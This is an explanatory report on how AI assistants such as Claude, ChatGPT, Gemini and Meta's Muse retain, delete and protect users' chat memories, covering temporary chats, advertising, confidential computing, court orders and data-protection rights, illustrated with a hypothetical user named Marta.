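Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status to memory, even if the user asks. It saves other sensitive topics, such as health, only if the user allows it, and removes those items if the user later changes their mind. Gemini has no such default, and when its Memory feature is on, it may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise replies.

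### Why a note can outlive its chat

Deleting a chat in Claude doesn't delete the notes that Claude made from it. In the older version, which some organisations still use, it does. The difference comes from how each version builds the record. The older one regularly rewrites a summary of the whole chat history. If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the chats, the record is roughly

$$R = f(C_1, \dots, C_n),$$

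and once a user deletes a chat, the next update leaves it out. The current version adds to its notes during each chat:

$$R_n = g(R_{n-1}, C_n).$$

Deleting an earlier chat doesn't change $R_n$, because the software has already used that chat and doesn't go back to it. The user has to find and delete the note separately.

Rebuilding the summary isn't a complete remedy either. If Marta deletes her March chat about the clinic, her April chat about low-sugar dinners still contains evidence of diabetes. Later chats can also contain replies the assistant based on the deleted one.

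ChatGPT's saved memories can also remain after users delete the chats they came from. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a memory completely to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

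Gemini stops using a past chat for personalisation once the user deletes it. But if a human reviewer has already read the chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years. Google disconnects that copy from the user's account, but the text can still contain details that identify the user. Deleting a chat also doesn't affect data that Gemini has already passed to other apps.

### How much a shorter history helps

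By default, Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months. Users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. Someone who sends five messages a day would have at most about 2,740 messages in the account under the default, and about 455 under the shortest setting.

The shorter period would probably do little to hide demographic facts. In the donated ChatGPT histories, a quarter of a user's messages, about 250 on average, revealed country and gender nearly as well as the full history did.

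Keeping chat history for only a short time better protects facts that someone mentions once, such as an allergy, and clues that reveal a secret only in combination. If Gemini deletes a chat containing a booking code in March, someone who gains access to the account in September can't match that code to a clinic's directory. This protection fails if the code survives in a note, an uploaded file or a copy outside the account. Deletion also doesn't limit what the provider could have inferred while it had the chat.

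### Temporary chats

All four companies offer chats that stay out of the normal history. MacRumors (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps logs of these chats in ChatGPT for 30 days. Anthropic also keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*, and doesn't train its models on them. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them either, though human reviewers may see them when Google investigates safety or abuse. Companies may keep flagged chats longer for legal purposes, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

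A temporary ChatGPT conversation doesn't create or update memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If Marta drafts a letter to her landlord in a temporary chat, the letter could still contain a detail remembered from March. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and ChatGPT can draw new memories from it.

Temporary chats reduce total exposure because what the user says in them won't be in the record if someone obtains it later. They also keep new disclosures out of the assistant's notes, which can lead users to disclose more. But they help only when the user recognises that a conversation is sensitive. Marta might ask about insulin in a temporary chat and then ask for low-sugar dinners in an ordinary one, which could point to the same condition.

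Employers can also obtain some of what people tell an assistant through a work account. Under Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, incognito chats don't appear in an employee's history, but the organisation can export them. Anthropic states that an organisation's owners can't view individual memories, yet the same help page lists memory entries among the data that administrators can export. Neither incognito mode nor the stated limit on viewing memories therefore reliably keeps information from an employer.

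### Training and advertising

Companies can use conversations for purposes unrelated to answering the user, such as training their models. ChatGPT and Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, both have a setting that controls whether conversations may be used for training. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Muse's setting is on by default. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders know very little about what companies remove from chats before training on them. Turning training off keeps future chats out of the training data, but the provider can still read and store them.

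Advertising policies differ between companies and even within one. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if this changes. OpenAI's help page on memory doesn't mention advertising. Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to choose ads and other content on its platforms (Meta, 2025). For example, a user who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots. But Meta doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, according to its *Introducing Muse* (2026). Meta expects to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee from transactions.

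Meta also doesn't show ads based on Meta AI conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, political views and several other sensitive topics. That should rule out an ad based on Marta saying she has diabetes. It is less clear whether the policy rules out an ad for sugar-free snacks based on her dinner requests, which Meta might treat as an interest in food. If she clicked on such an ad, the advertiser might learn something about her without seeing any of her chats.

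### Hardware that hides a chat from its operator

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to a company's server, but the server has to decrypt the message before a language model can process it. With confidential computing, the server decrypts the message inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that is meant to keep everyone out, including the company that runs the server.

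WhatsApp's system for AI features, Private Processing, shows how this works. As Meta (2025) describes it, the user's phone and the server go through these steps:

1. The protected hardware sends the phone a measurement of the software it is running. The measurement works like a fingerprint, so altered software should produce a different one.
2. The phone checks the measurement against a ledger kept by another company. This check is called attestation.
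3. If the measurement matches, the phone encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta and WhatsApp can't access.
4. The protected hardware decrypts the request and runs the model on it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute apply the same idea to requests that are too demanding for a phone.

The user no longer has to trust every employee with access to the servers, but still has to trust the chip, the measured software, the app that does the checking and the ledger. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found several flaws that compromised its privacy, all of which Meta has fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Some risks come from inputs that the measurement doesn't cover. If an operator can change the software's behaviour through a setting outside the fingerprint,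 the phone's check will still pass.

Public logs meant to let outsiders verify a private AI system can also fail. Meta AI's Incognito Chat uses Private Processing and saves nothing after a session ends, according to Meta. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the system's public logs and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and 10 had not been set up at all. This suggests that outsiders couldn't check Meta's promise in the way Meta had described, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

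If these safeguards work, the provider learns far less about the user, and an employee, hacker or court that gains access to its ordinary servers finds no readable chats there. But the safeguards set no numerical limit on how much privacy a user can lose. They protect the user only if they have no serious flaws, and a single one could expose everything at once.

### Adding memory to protected hardware

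Incognito Chat keeps no memory, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem. An assistant with persistent memory has to store the record between sessions, and someone must hold the key that decrypts it.

In Meta's Muse, each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's cloud, which also stores the user's data. This keeps users' agents apart but doesn't prevent Meta from accessing the data. Meta promised a confidential version for later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it".

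The user's key would protect the stored record, but some data also leaves the machine. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Muse at launch sent limited data elsewhere to run the language model and report on how the system was working. Meta's announcement of the confidential version doesn't explain how it will protect data sent to the model. If the model runs on ordinary servers, the key won't hide that part of the conversation from Meta.

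Even a fully encrypted memory can leak information through how it is used. Lin and colleagues point out that a cloud host may observe when an agent reads from memory, and that protected hardware can reveal patterns of access. Suppose the host can't read Marta's notes but sees the software fetch the same encrypted block whenever she contacts the meal planner or a pharmacy. The host could guess that the block concerns food or health. Hiding the pattern would require extra reads or some other disguise.

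An alternative called secure multi-party computation splits the data between several servers, so that none can read it alone. The user has to trust that the operators won't combine their shares. Lin and colleagues note that the permitted outputs still reflect the private inputs.

The main limit of protected hardware is also that it doesn't hide what the assistant sends to others. If the assistant asks a hotel for a refrigerator, the hotel reads the same message and can draw the same conclusion wherever the model ran. The same applies to search companies. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered dietary preferences to refine a web search for a restaurant.

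Muse has a separate program, the Sentinel, that must approve everything the agent sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. It could stop a message that openly states a diagnosis, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention any running total of what approved messages reveal together.

### Keeping the record on the device

If both the notes and the model stay on Marta's phone, the provider doesn't receive her record. She then has to trust the phone, its operating system and anyone who can unlock it. If only the notes stay there and a cloud model writes the replies, the provider still sees whatever notes the phone adds to the prompt. Lin and colleagues warn that local storage puts no lasting limit on privacy loss if the assistant uploads summaries, or if a cloud server can track how the assistant's instructions change over time.

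Storing chats on a user's device can make them easier for investigators and lawyers to obtain. The Washington Post found a dozen legal proceedings over two years in which chatbot conversations appeared in public court records, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). In many of them, investigators or lawyers had taken the transcripts from users' devices, not from the AI companies. A private cloud service wouldn't have prevented this if the user's phone displayed the same chats, and neither would storing the chats only on the phone.

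### When a court wants the chats

A court order can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright dispute with The New York Times that involved almost none of those users. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed, though readers can still infer users' attributes from what remains.

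Chats also lack the automatic protection people may expect from a confidential conversation. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer. Tech Times UK reports that in a survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, 75% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations.

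A provider has less to hand over if it deletes data before any legal duty to keep it arises, or if it can never read the data. But stored chats can also help users and their families by showing how an assistant treated someone in distress. Relatives of people who died by suicide after using ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, and MacRumors notes that the families would have had far less evidence without recovered chat logs.

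### Legal rights over inferred facts

The notes in an assistant's memory are easier to regulate than facts a model absorbs during training. Loomba and Leong explain that applications usually keep notes in identifiable, searchable storage, much like a customer database, so legal duties about access, correction, deletion and security can apply to them.

Those duties can cover the conclusions an assistant draws about users as well as what users tell it. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, inferences used to profile someone count as personal information, and consumers have a right to correct inaccurate information. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Loomba and Leong describe a user with a gluten allergy who asks about a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the user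 no longer has the allergy, storing that conclusion creates a legal accuracy problem and could lead to poor dinner recommendations.

The GDPR also includes a right to erasure, with exceptions such as when a company needs the data for legal claims. For Gemini's Memory feature in Europe, Google relies on consent, which the user can withdraw at any time. But Google also lists using past conversations to customise its services under "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Withdrawing consent for one feature therefore doesn't end every other use of the same chats, though a user can object to processing based on legitimate interests.

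These rights work best against a false or unwanted entry and less well against an inference that anyone can repeat. Suppose Marta's provider has stored "User probably has diabetes" and she has the entry deleted. Her notes about the clinic and the low-sugar dinners are accurate, so she has nothing to correct in them, and anyone who reads them could reach the same conclusion. She could delete those notes too, but the assistant would stop suggesting suitable dinners. Deleting a false entry is often more private than correcting it, because a correction can require her to disclose the true fact.

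Legally required deletion reduces what a future thief or employee can find, but a request to the assistant's provider doesn't cover data held by other companies. If the meal planner has stored an inference that Marta has diabetes, she would have to find out about it and then send a separate request to the company that runs the planner.

Health law can set stricter conditions, but whether it applies depends on who handles the data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers organisations such as clinics and insurers, and contractors that handle patient data for them. OpenAI turns improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it, because OpenAI's HIPAA contracts don't cover the feature. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude's memory to organisations with HIPAA agreements. Marta's clinic would therefore have to handle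 her medical data without these features, but Marta can type the same facts into her personal account, where HIPAA generally doesn't apply.

### Does any provider publish a total?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their limits in days, topics and permissions. None of their memory and privacy pages cited here gives an epsilon for one person's memory, or any other cap on what an observer could learn from the assistant's replies over months or years. Google's 72-hour limit and Anthropic's 30-day limit apply only to what the companies themselves store.

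Researchers haven't yet filled this gap for products in everyday use. Lin and colleagues surveyed work published up to November 10, 2026, and the direct evidence they found on protecting a personal agent's lasting memory came from controlled experiments.
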